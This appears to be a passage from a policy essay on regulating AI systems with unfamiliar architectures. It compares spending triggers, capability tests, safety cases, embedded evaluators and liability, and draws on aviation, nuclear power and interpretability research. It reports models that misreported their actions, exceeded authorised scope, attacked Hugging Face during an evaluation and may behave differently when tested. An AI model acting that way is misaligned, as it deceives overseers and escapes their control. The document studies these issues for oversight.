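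An invented example makes them easier to compare. A company with 25 employees sells a system that runs the robots in chemistry laboratories. The system, which isn't a transformer, takes in sensor readings and chemical structures, sends instructions to the equipment without producing any text, and adjusts its weights after every experiment. The company spent $15 million on it last year and trained it with 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the amount at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. After eight months in customers' laboratories, the system can work out how to make something very dangerous, which it couldn't do when it went on sale.

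### Regulating the company

Entity-based regulation applies to a developer because of its size or activities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, offers sample wording for such a law. The law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The evidence of this spending is in the company's accounts, which officials already know how to check.

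They compare AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's safe product can suddenly become risky if something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole business. AI systems change quickly, and some of the risks have little to do with any particular model. For example, a company might guard a powerful new algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it.

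A spending trigger also avoids some very hard questions that a compute threshold raises. If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computation used to run it count as training? If a company uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient architecture, then trains a small model with that architecture, should the rules cover the small model too? Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but different states could answer them differently, and companies could design their training to stay just under the threshold.

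The duties could range from publishing information to licences and constant inspections like those for a nuclear plant. In one version, a company would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would also have to disclose any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new algorithm. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to disclose its decision to loop some of GPT-6 Astra's layers if it had expected a substantial gain from doing so.

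The sample wording isn't completely neutral about technology. It defines the covered research as "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" trained on large and varied data. The word "particularly" leaves room for other designs, but a court might still have to decide whether living neurons are "comparable". Lawmakers could avoid that question by deleting the phrase.

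A company might try to avoid the law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. The law also wouldn't cover small companies such as the laboratory company, which spends 1.5% of the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, their approach would still be needed for the largest ones but wouldn't be enough. For the rest, they write, "we do not have any very good answer", though they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

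Lawfare describes a variation that the US executive branch is considering, a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to join. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could probably rewrite its rules for a new architecture faster than Congress could. Critics worry that the industry would control it, but Lawfare argues that careful governance design could limit this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to have their own standards body by early 2027, according to the blogger Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The laboratory company isn't a frontier developer, so neither organisation would help with it.

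### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra duties begin. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities.

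This approach seems much better suited to the laboratory system. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, defends compute as a measure because it tracks ability closely "for a given type of AI model". The laboratory system is a different type, so its low training compute is weak evidence of what it can do. Tests measure ability directly, and regulators can repeat them as the system learns. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically plan to test during training, before release and afterwards.

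But someone has to run the test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applies only to developers who find dangerous abilities, developers have a reason not to look. The duty to test should probably depend on something else. For example, a law could require a basic test of any AI system that controls hazardous equipment, and add further duties only if the result was worrying. This needn't be too expensive for a small company. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers behind the frontier, starts with low-cost evaluations and keeps the more demanding measures for models that cross certain thresholds.

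The test also has to suit the system. Many tests of dangerous chemical knowledge use written questions. The laboratory system can't read them, so it would score zero, and a careless regulator might conclude that it was safe. Written tests could also underestimate a system that understands text but does its best work in some other form, and that error would be harder to notice.

Evaluators can get around this by testing outcomes. They could ask one group of novices to use the system and a simulated laboratory to make a harmless compound that is about as hard to make as a dangerous one. A second group would attempt the same task with ordinary software. If the first group did much better, the system would have crossed a threshold, whatever was happening inside it. The same experiment would work for a chatbot. It would take longer than a questionnaire, though, and evaluators would still have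 to guess which outcomes to test.

By contrast, OpenAI's latest proposal moves towards a single text-based measure. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on development based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to reading chains of thought. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, suggested successive thresholds of this kind, starting with one focused on monitorability.

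The usual formula for the logarithm of perplexity is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in a passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower number. Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.7.

Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that companies split text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −90 for each. If one company splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their models score 0.75 and 0.6, and the second appears to have passed the limit. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem, but others would remain. Pachocki acknowledges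 that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published scores also depend on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The laboratory system doesn't predict text, so it would have no score.

A suitable test can still fail if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, contrasts this with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps the method secret, so forced disclosure would mostly solve the problem. But if a system recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour, even full access to its weights and training logs may not reveal what it would do elsewhere. Rost presents this pattern as a hypothesis,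 having rated only six governance arrangements and without other raters. Astra's frequent awareness of being tested suggests the same problem, though, so a good test result shouldn't be the only evidence.

### Requiring an argument for safety

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The approach is unusually flexible because the developer chooses the evidence. A regulator doesn't need to know in advance what a safe system looks like, because the developer has to explain why the system should be trusted, however strange its architecture.

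*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the main arguments a developer could make, and the laboratory system shows how much an architecture affects them:

- **The system isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.** This was true when the laboratory system went on sale, but it stopped being true within eight months. The company could make the argument only if it froze the weights or tested the system often enough.
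- **Safeguards would prevent the harm.** The company could install a separate program that checks every instruction and refuses to handle certain chemicals. This argument depends much less on understanding what happens inside the system.
- **The system wouldn't use its abilities to cause harm.** The company would need good evidence about how the system behaves in situations nobody has tested. It would be hard to get for a system that keeps changing and never writes down its reasons.

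So the company would probably rely on safeguards outside the system. It would also have to show that these safeguards kept working as the system learned, for example that the system couldn't find a way to make a forbidden product from permitted ingredients.

OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

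According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documents must cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The senior reviewers include a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

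OpenAI has put at least some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Zvi wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

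People who distrust safety cases argue that a company can write a persuasive document about a dangerous machine, and this has happened. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible answer because it gives someone the job of disagreeing, but the dissenter and the reviewers with a veto all work for the company. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the argument, and it would be safer if they could also stop a run.

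OpenAI's version also assumes an architecture in which dangerous abilities emerge during a training run, which has a beginning and an end and which somebody can stop. The laboratory system acquired its abilities while customers were using it, so there was no training run to review. A law could instead require a safety case before the sale of any AI system that controls hazardous equipment, and a new one when the system learns something that undermines the old argument. The laboratory company would then have had to explain, before its first sale, what would happen if the system got better at chemistry.

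### Putting evaluators inside companies

An outside evaluator who works inside the company can notice a new design before anyone has written a rule about it. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This kind of oversight requires only that a company agree to it or that a law name the company. Evaluators can use whatever they see as evidence, including failed experiments and internal arguments that would never appear in a published report.

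This could work for any architecture if the evaluators can find out what it is and understand it, but neither is certain. Anthropic's staff can't share architectures with METR, so an evaluator working inside the company might know that a new model was harder to monitor without knowing why. An expert on transformers may also not know what to look for in a spiking chip, and very few evaluators have the expertise that an unusual design would require.

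Evaluators may also become too friendly with the company, or too dependent on it. Anthropic's draft federal bill would partly address this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, and a laboratory could pay them only if the payment didn't depend on their findings. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The payment rule protects the evaluators' fee for one assessment, but a laboratory could still hire someone more lenient next time, so it would be better for the department to assign evaluators.

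The bill's list of risks is narrow. According to Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. A system that helped someone make a chemical weapon wouldn't seem to qualify, because it would be doing what its user asked. A rule that doesn't mention architecture can still fail to cover a new system if lawmakers considered only the dangers of older ones.

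Current proposals concern frontier developers, so none of this would apply to the laboratory company. A permanent team of five would also equal a fifth of its workforce, so occasional inspections would be more realistic. These could focus on what the system had learned since the last visit.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability already applies to everyone. If a company's carelessness injures someone, the victim can usually sue, whatever architecture the product uses. The court needs evidence of what happened, who caused it and, in many cases, whether the company took reasonable care, but it doesn't need a definition of AI. Liability is therefore the only one of the five approaches that certainly covers the laboratory company today. It takes effect only after the harm, though the fear of being sued may make the company more careful in advance.

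There are good reasons to doubt that liability would work here. If the laboratory system caused $500 million of harm and the company had $10 million in assets, it could pay only 2% of the damages, so its owners have much less reason to spend money on safety than a large company would. Victims would also struggle to prove their case, because the system's weights would have changed since the accident and it would have left no written reasoning. Lawmakers could require companies to keep records of each version, and let courts presume carelessness when a company can't produce them.

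Compulsory insurance would partly solve the shortage of money, and an insurer would examine the system before an accident. Owners of large American nuclear plants have had to carry liability insurance since 1957. If an insurer put the chance of a $500 million accident at 1 in 1,000 a year, it would have to charge the laboratory company at least $500,000 a year, which the company could perhaps afford. At 1 in 50, the premium would be at least $10 million, two-thirds of what the company spends on the system.

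Insurers normally estimate the odds of an accident from past accidents, but a new architecture has none. They might refuse to cover it, and compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban on unfamiliar designs. That would be less of a drawback for a system that could kill many people. An insurer could instead offer limited cover to a small number of laboratories, require particular safeguards, and lower the premium as evidence accumulated. But nobody can insure against a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the insurers, so liability can't be the main protection against one.

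People also disagree about whether companies that follow safety rules should still be liable. In a proposal separate from his work with Ramakrishnan, Ball suggests that the government license private standards bodies. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that the aim is to settle when a developer is liable for what its customers do with a model. Developers that chose to meet a body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' actions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with new safety laws, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

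Amodei's version seems better for unfamiliar architectures. A standard written for chatbots might be useless for a system that runs laboratory robots. If meeting that standard protected the company from lawsuits, the company would have little reason to look for dangers the standard missed.

| Approach | When it would apply to the laboratory system | What it could demand | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
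| Entity-based regulation | Only if the company's spending passed $1 billion a year | Nothing before then | Danger comes from the biggest spenders |
| Capability thresholds | When someone ran a suitable test | Safeguards, or withdrawal from sale | Someone has a reason to test, and the test suits the system |
| Safety cases | Before sale, if the law covered hazardous equipment; never under OpenAI's version | A convincing argument, and a new one when the system changes | Reviewers can tell a good argument from a bad one |
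| Embedded evaluators | Not under current proposals | Access to staff, records and experiments | Evaluators understand the design and can see it |
| Liability and insurance | Liability after harm; insurance before sale, if compulsory | Compensation; safeguards as a condition of cover | Victims can trace the harm, and someone can pay |

### Novel designs in aviation and nuclear power

With these approaches, regulators who learn of an unfamiliar system still have to decide what to require of it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades.

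An aircraft manufacturer in the United States needs the Federal Aviation Administration to approve each new type of aircraft. If a design has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, the agency writes special conditions for that design, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to those rules. The agency therefore doesn't have to rewrite its general rules before it can approve the aircraft.

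In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, because it had written its existing rules for older types of battery. The conditions included a requirement that Boeing prevent the batteries from overheating uncontrollably. But in January 2013 one battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and another began to smoke during a flight in Japan. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then, so the actual rate was more than 200 times the estimate. In Boston the failure also spread from one cell to the others, which hadn't happened in Boeing's tests.

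The FAA grounded the 787 for about three months while Boeing redesigned the battery and its enclosure. Special conditions are a good way to deal with a new design quickly, but their value depends on the tests behind them. They worked reasonably well here because the agency could find and ground every 787, whereas it couldn't find and shut down every copy of a downloaded model.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its rules around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. Its rule on emergency cooling, for example, limits the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel to 2,200°F, but some newer designs dissolve the fuel in molten salt and have no tubes. Their developers could ask for exemptions, but they might need many. In 2019 Congress told the commission to create a framework for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The commission published its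 full proposal, known as Part 53, in October 2024.

The older design criteria require a reactor to have a containment structure that forms an "essentially leak-tight barrier", which for most plants means a massive steel and concrete building. Part 53, as proposed, requires the developer to limit the release of radioactive material but lets the developer choose how. One test is that a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in any two-hour period after an accidental release began. A developer might meet it with fuel particles whose ceramic coatings trap the radioactive material, supported by other barriers. The older rules used the same dose limit but also required the containment structure.

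AI regulators must likewise choose between requiring a particular component, such as a readable chain of thought, and requiring a result. The conditional gate proposed for hidden reasoning takes the second approach, since it requires only that monitors catch sabotage, by whatever means.

The hard part is showing that a system achieves the result. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living nearby. Americans' overall risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for a plant was about 5 in 10 million a year. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets such a goal because they understand the physics and know how often the parts fail. If two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and they fail independently, both will fail about once in a million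 attempts.

AI researchers can't do this calculation. They may know how often a model refused dangerous requests in a test, but not how often it will refuse next year's requests from people trying to trick it. Two safeguards built on similar models may also fail for the same reason, so researchers shouldn't multiply their failure rates as they could for independent pumps. OpenAI says it doubts rigorous safety cases for a related reason, which is that new complexities emerge at each level of ability. A regulator who demanded a failure rate of one in a million would probably get an estimate, but it wouldn't be very reliable.

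Special conditions for the laboratory system would therefore have to rely more on limits and less on predictions. The FAA's method still helps, because it starts from the particular design. A regulator could allow the system into ten laboratories at first and require a separate program to check its instructions. It could also make the company retest the system every month and switch off learning if its skill at certain kinds of chemistry passed a set level, much as a change control plan does for a medical device. But regulators find out about new aircraft and reactor designs because the designers have to apply for approval before they can operate anything, whereas the laboratory company could start selling its system without applying.

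## Why require controllability and interpretability from the outset?

A law could close the gap that the laboratory company slipped through by making developers show, before they scale up a new design, that people can control it and understand it. Controllability is how far people can direct, correct, limit and stop a system. Interpretability is how far they can understand from its internal workings why it does what it does. The argument for requiring both early goes like this:

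1. Building in the features that make a system governable costs less than adding them later.
2. Once a design works, money, users and competition make it hard to abandon.
3. Signs of trouble may come too late for anyone to correct a capable system.
4. Developers should therefore show control and understanding before they scale up.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to tell what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Croy (1996) repeats Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change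 how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Cars are very hard to change now that everyone knows about these problems.

Collingridge thought that attempts to predict a new technology's effects would fail, so people should choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and fix cheaply. People often cite his dilemma as a reason to regulate early, which is a slightly different lesson. For AI, discovering mistakes depends partly on interpretability, and fixing them depends on controllability.

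Frontier AI looks like the kind of technology Collingridge distrusted. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists his signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A billion-dollar training run in a purpose-built data centre has most of them. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones, and wanted societies to keep several technical options open.

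### Building in or adding on

Whether it is cheaper to build in a safeguard from the outset than to add it later depends on which part of the system it involves. If a model has learned to reason in hidden states, its developer can't make that reasoning readable by attaching another program, and may have to train a different model. A company also can't recover training data it didn't keep.

Safeguards outside the model are easier to add. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its network controls, monitoring and alignment requirements. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks to do so. Some larger runs were delayed longer. These changes delayed training but didn't require a new architecture.

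Safeguards added late can still be expensive to run. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI accepted a 20% compute overhead for its new safety monitoring. An overhead of that size would add $200 million a year to a $1 billion annual budget for running models. But nobody has published the cost of designing a model that needs less monitoring, so the 20% figure doesn't show that acting earlier would have been cheaper. The monitorability tax, which is the added cost of keeping a model easy to monitor, is just as uncertain.

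Croy thinks this uncertainty undermines Collingridge's advice. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be any pollution. A developer can't spend its whole budget on finding and correcting errors that might turn out to be rare or trivial, so it needs some idea of how much correctability is worth buying.

This is a good objection to demanding correctability in a technology that nobody understands at all. But as Croy also points out, few technologies are that new. People could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a car in 1908. A looped transformer is more like the electric car, because engineers can calculate its opaque serial depth before training and already know which kind of monitoring the extra depth might weaken. The effects of a powerful computer made of living neurons would be harder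 to predict, like those of the car in 1908.

An AI system with an unfamiliar design may also cause familiar kinds of harm, for example by breaking into hospital computers. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and finds that regulators have often managed new technologies well when the technologies caused harm in ways people already understood. A system that conceals what it is doing is less familiar, and Parson found that newly discovered ways of causing harm took longer to control and caused more conflict.

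### Models are easier to abandon than designs

AI companies replace their models every few months, so a single model doesn't become entrenched in the way that cars did, but an architecture can. Engineers have written a great deal of software for the transformer and gained a lot of experience with it. When reinforcement learning failed to improve Ouro, a looped model, its developers partly blamed software of this kind.

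This entrenchment probably helps overseers for now, since it favours a design that has to write out its long reasoning. But if companies rebuilt their software and data centres around hidden reasoning, they might find it just as hard to leave. Competition would make this worse because, according to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that rivals tend to perfect the same technology instead of exploring alternatives. Regulators would therefore find it easiest to set conditions before the leading companies depend on hidden reasoning, though this doesn't require forbidding every small loop.

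### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Late correction works well enough when people can undo the harm. Car makers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments made them cleaner. Parson counts this as a qualified success because regulation did catch up, but only if the environment can withstand the damage without a sudden or irreversible collapse.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, where the timing of a response matters. Closing a border early can prevent an outbreak, even if officials know little about the disease. Once the disease has spread, they know much more, but closing the border may achieve almost nothing. The comparison seems fair for a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download, but less so for a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

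On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The decision was a real test of late correction. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't identify.

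The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before it finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. OpenAI may therefore have made the model harder to control partly by making it more persistent, though the company was still investigating the cause.

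Opponents of early requirements can reasonably cite this case. The company found the fault in its own tests and withheld a finished model it had expected to sell, without needing a rule about architecture.

But the decision came very close to the planned launch, and it was up to OpenAI. Withholding a release also doesn't prevent harm during development. OpenAI's agents, for example, had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The tests worked because the model misbehaved in them. A model that recognised the tests might have behaved well until after its release.

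OpenAI also gave up much less than an architecture when it shelved GPT-6.1. It planned to keep refining the underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These facts do not show that OpenAI rushed the new model, but a delay of a few weeks is weak evidence that a company would abandon a design it had spent years developing.

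The case also shows a weakness in the argument for early requirements, because an early demonstration of control can't replace tests of each new version. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but GPT-6.1 then fell short in this respect. If a law had required OpenAI to demonstrate control only once, using GPT-6 Astra, the company might well have passed.

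### Understanding a system and controlling it

A system can be easy to understand but hard to stop. Programmers may have read every line of a computer worm and still be unable to delete it from machines they don't control. Understanding a model's reasoning doesn't ensure that it stays within its limits either. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

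People can also control things they don't fully understand, such as a dish of neurons. Nuclear power is a more serious example. Parson explains that a reactor can fail through complicated chains of events that engineers can't fully calculate, and that serious accidents are too rare for them to learn much from. Yet the United States has had only one large commercial reactor failure, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and it exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero.

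Parson attributes the industry's record to several layers of safeguards, a small number of sites with competent operators, and wide agreement that strict control is necessary. AI only partly meets these conditions. Few companies can train the largest models, but anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model, and politicians still disagree about whether strict control is necessary.

A regulator needs the two properties for different purposes:

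| Purpose | What the regulator mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Stopping an accident in progress | Controllability |
| Telling a rejected job applicant the reason | Interpretability |
| Finding out why an accident happened | Interpretability, and records of the version involved |
| Repairing a fault | Interpretability to find the cause, and controllability to change it |
| Judging how a system will behave in situations nobody has tested | Interpretability |
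| Limiting the damage from a system nobody understands | Controllability |

Control may be enough for a laboratory prototype on a few isolated machines. A hospital that relies on a system to recommend treatments also needs interpretability, because switching the system off leaves doctors without its advice and doesn't show which earlier recommendations were wrong.

Controllability and interpretability become harder to separate as systems get more capable. Unlike a reactor, which doesn't look for ways around its safety valves, AI agents have already found ways around their restrictions. To be confident that an off switch would work on such an agent, its operator may need to understand whether it would try to avoid being switched off. Control without understanding is therefore a reasonable basis for small experiments, but a much weaker one for a very capable agent with internet access.

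### What early requirements could get wrong

The most serious objection is that early rules could lock in today's architecture. A law requiring every system to write a chain of thought, for example, would favour transformers over designs that might be easier to oversee in some other way. It would forbid a system that produced no written reasoning, even if people could reliably read its internal states. Collingridge would probably have disliked such a law because it closes off options.

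As a compromise, Croy suggests that some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct, though not every new technology has to be. Governments could follow this advice by funding readable designs and allowing small experiments with unreadable ones. This approach works less well once a design becomes dangerous, since a safer alternative in another laboratory doesn't reduce that danger.

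Early requirements could also favour large companies. If demonstrating control and understanding cost $5 million, a company spending $1 billion a year on AI would pay 0.5% of its budget, while the laboratory company, which spends $15 million, would pay a third. *Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical study of private AI regulators, finds that deterring more unsafe behaviour often means slowing companies down where the risks are low. Exempting small, harmless systems would help, but somebody would have to decide which systems are harmless.

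Lawmakers may also demand things that nobody can measure yet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulating frontier AI requires answering questions that have no good answers now, and that some may never have any. A rule that gets its definitions wrong can restrict too much or too little. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites early regulation of cyber activities as a case where governments went too far, while Parson describes legislators' clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists easily got around.

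This objection is stronger against requiring interpretability than against requiring controllability. An inspector can ask an operator to stop a system, time how long it takes, and check whether the operator can restore an earlier version. There is no comparable test of whether people understand a large model. Even the measure of opaque serial depth, which covers only a small part of that question, can change by more than half depending on the counting method. Lawmakers could therefore set firm requirements for control now and ask developers only for evidence about interpretability until researchers agree on how to measure it.

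### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a design is dangerous. Suppose the evidence about monitoring is unclear for the hypothetical prototype with ten times the opaque serial depth of its predecessor. Parson describes a current regulatory culture in which research and technology may go ahead unless there is a strongly established and compelling reason to stop them. Officials would have to make the case against the prototype even though the laboratory holds most of the evidence, so the prototype would go ahead.

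If the law instead required the laboratory to show first that it could control and understand the system, the same unclear evidence would stop it from scaling up. It seems right to put the burden of proof on the laboratory, which has the best access to the evidence. But a law that required proof of safety would amount to a ban on new designs, because no developer could provide it.

Collingridge's view suggests a more practical burden. Genus and Stirling explain that he rejected the idea that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it, because people will always make mistakes. On that view, the laboratory would have to show that people would soon notice a serious mistake and could reverse it without great expense, rather than prove that its prototype was safe. It might manage this for a small model on its own servers, with the old model ready to take over. This would be much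 harder if the laboratory planned to publish the weights.

Croy would put some of the burden of proof on the people who want the requirement, who would have to show that the likely mistakes are bad enough to outweigh the drawbacks of control. They could do this easily for a system that might help someone attack a power grid, but not for one that sorts holiday photographs. OpenAI already varies its own duties in a similar way. In its *Path to Astra*, Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity called for stronger safeguards. A law on new architectures could likewise require more evidence as a design approached dangerous abilities, starting with forecasts from smaller versions.

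The burden can also change as people learn more. Parson argues that governments should be willing to adopt controls before they fully understand a risk, as long as they can later tighten, loosen or redesign them. This would shift power from elected legislators to technical agencies, which he recognises as a problem for democratic accountability. Regular reviews would help if the agency had to justify keeping each requirement. Otherwise, a rule that lawmakers adopted because nobody understood a design could stay in force after people had come to understand it.

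## Can capable systems be built to be interpretable and controllable?

A law that requires interpretability and control from the outset makes sense only if engineers can build systems that have both and are still worth using. They can do this for small models and narrow tasks. For large general-purpose systems, most of the proposals have not been built, and in the largest working example people can see only the last step of the computation.

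### Models small enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 paper about high-stakes decisions such as bail. Companies often trained an opaque model, then a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argued that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that one that always agreed would make the original unnecessary.

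She also disputed the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. One of her examples was COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending. A model with three short rules was about as accurate. It predicted an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant's lawyer can check these rules by hand and argue that they are unfair.

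Her argument is strongest for data in tables, where people already understand what each column means. Language models start from tokens, and nobody has found a short list of rules that a program could follow to write an essay.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make transformers themselves interpretable. They trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread one idea across thousands of units, as ordinary networks do.

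They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as much of the model as it could while keeping performance above a set level. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by freezing parts of the model at their average values. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but it did much worse when they froze only the circuit.

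Researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model misjudge the depth. It did, and very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

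But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. A researcher also needed about a day to interpret each circuit, even though the team had chosen circuits that looked simple. The method hasn't yet worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of frontier models.

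They hope instead to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translated between the two models' internal states. Changing the quotation mark signal in the sparse model made the ordinary one much more likely to choose the other mark. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

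### A language model with labelled concepts

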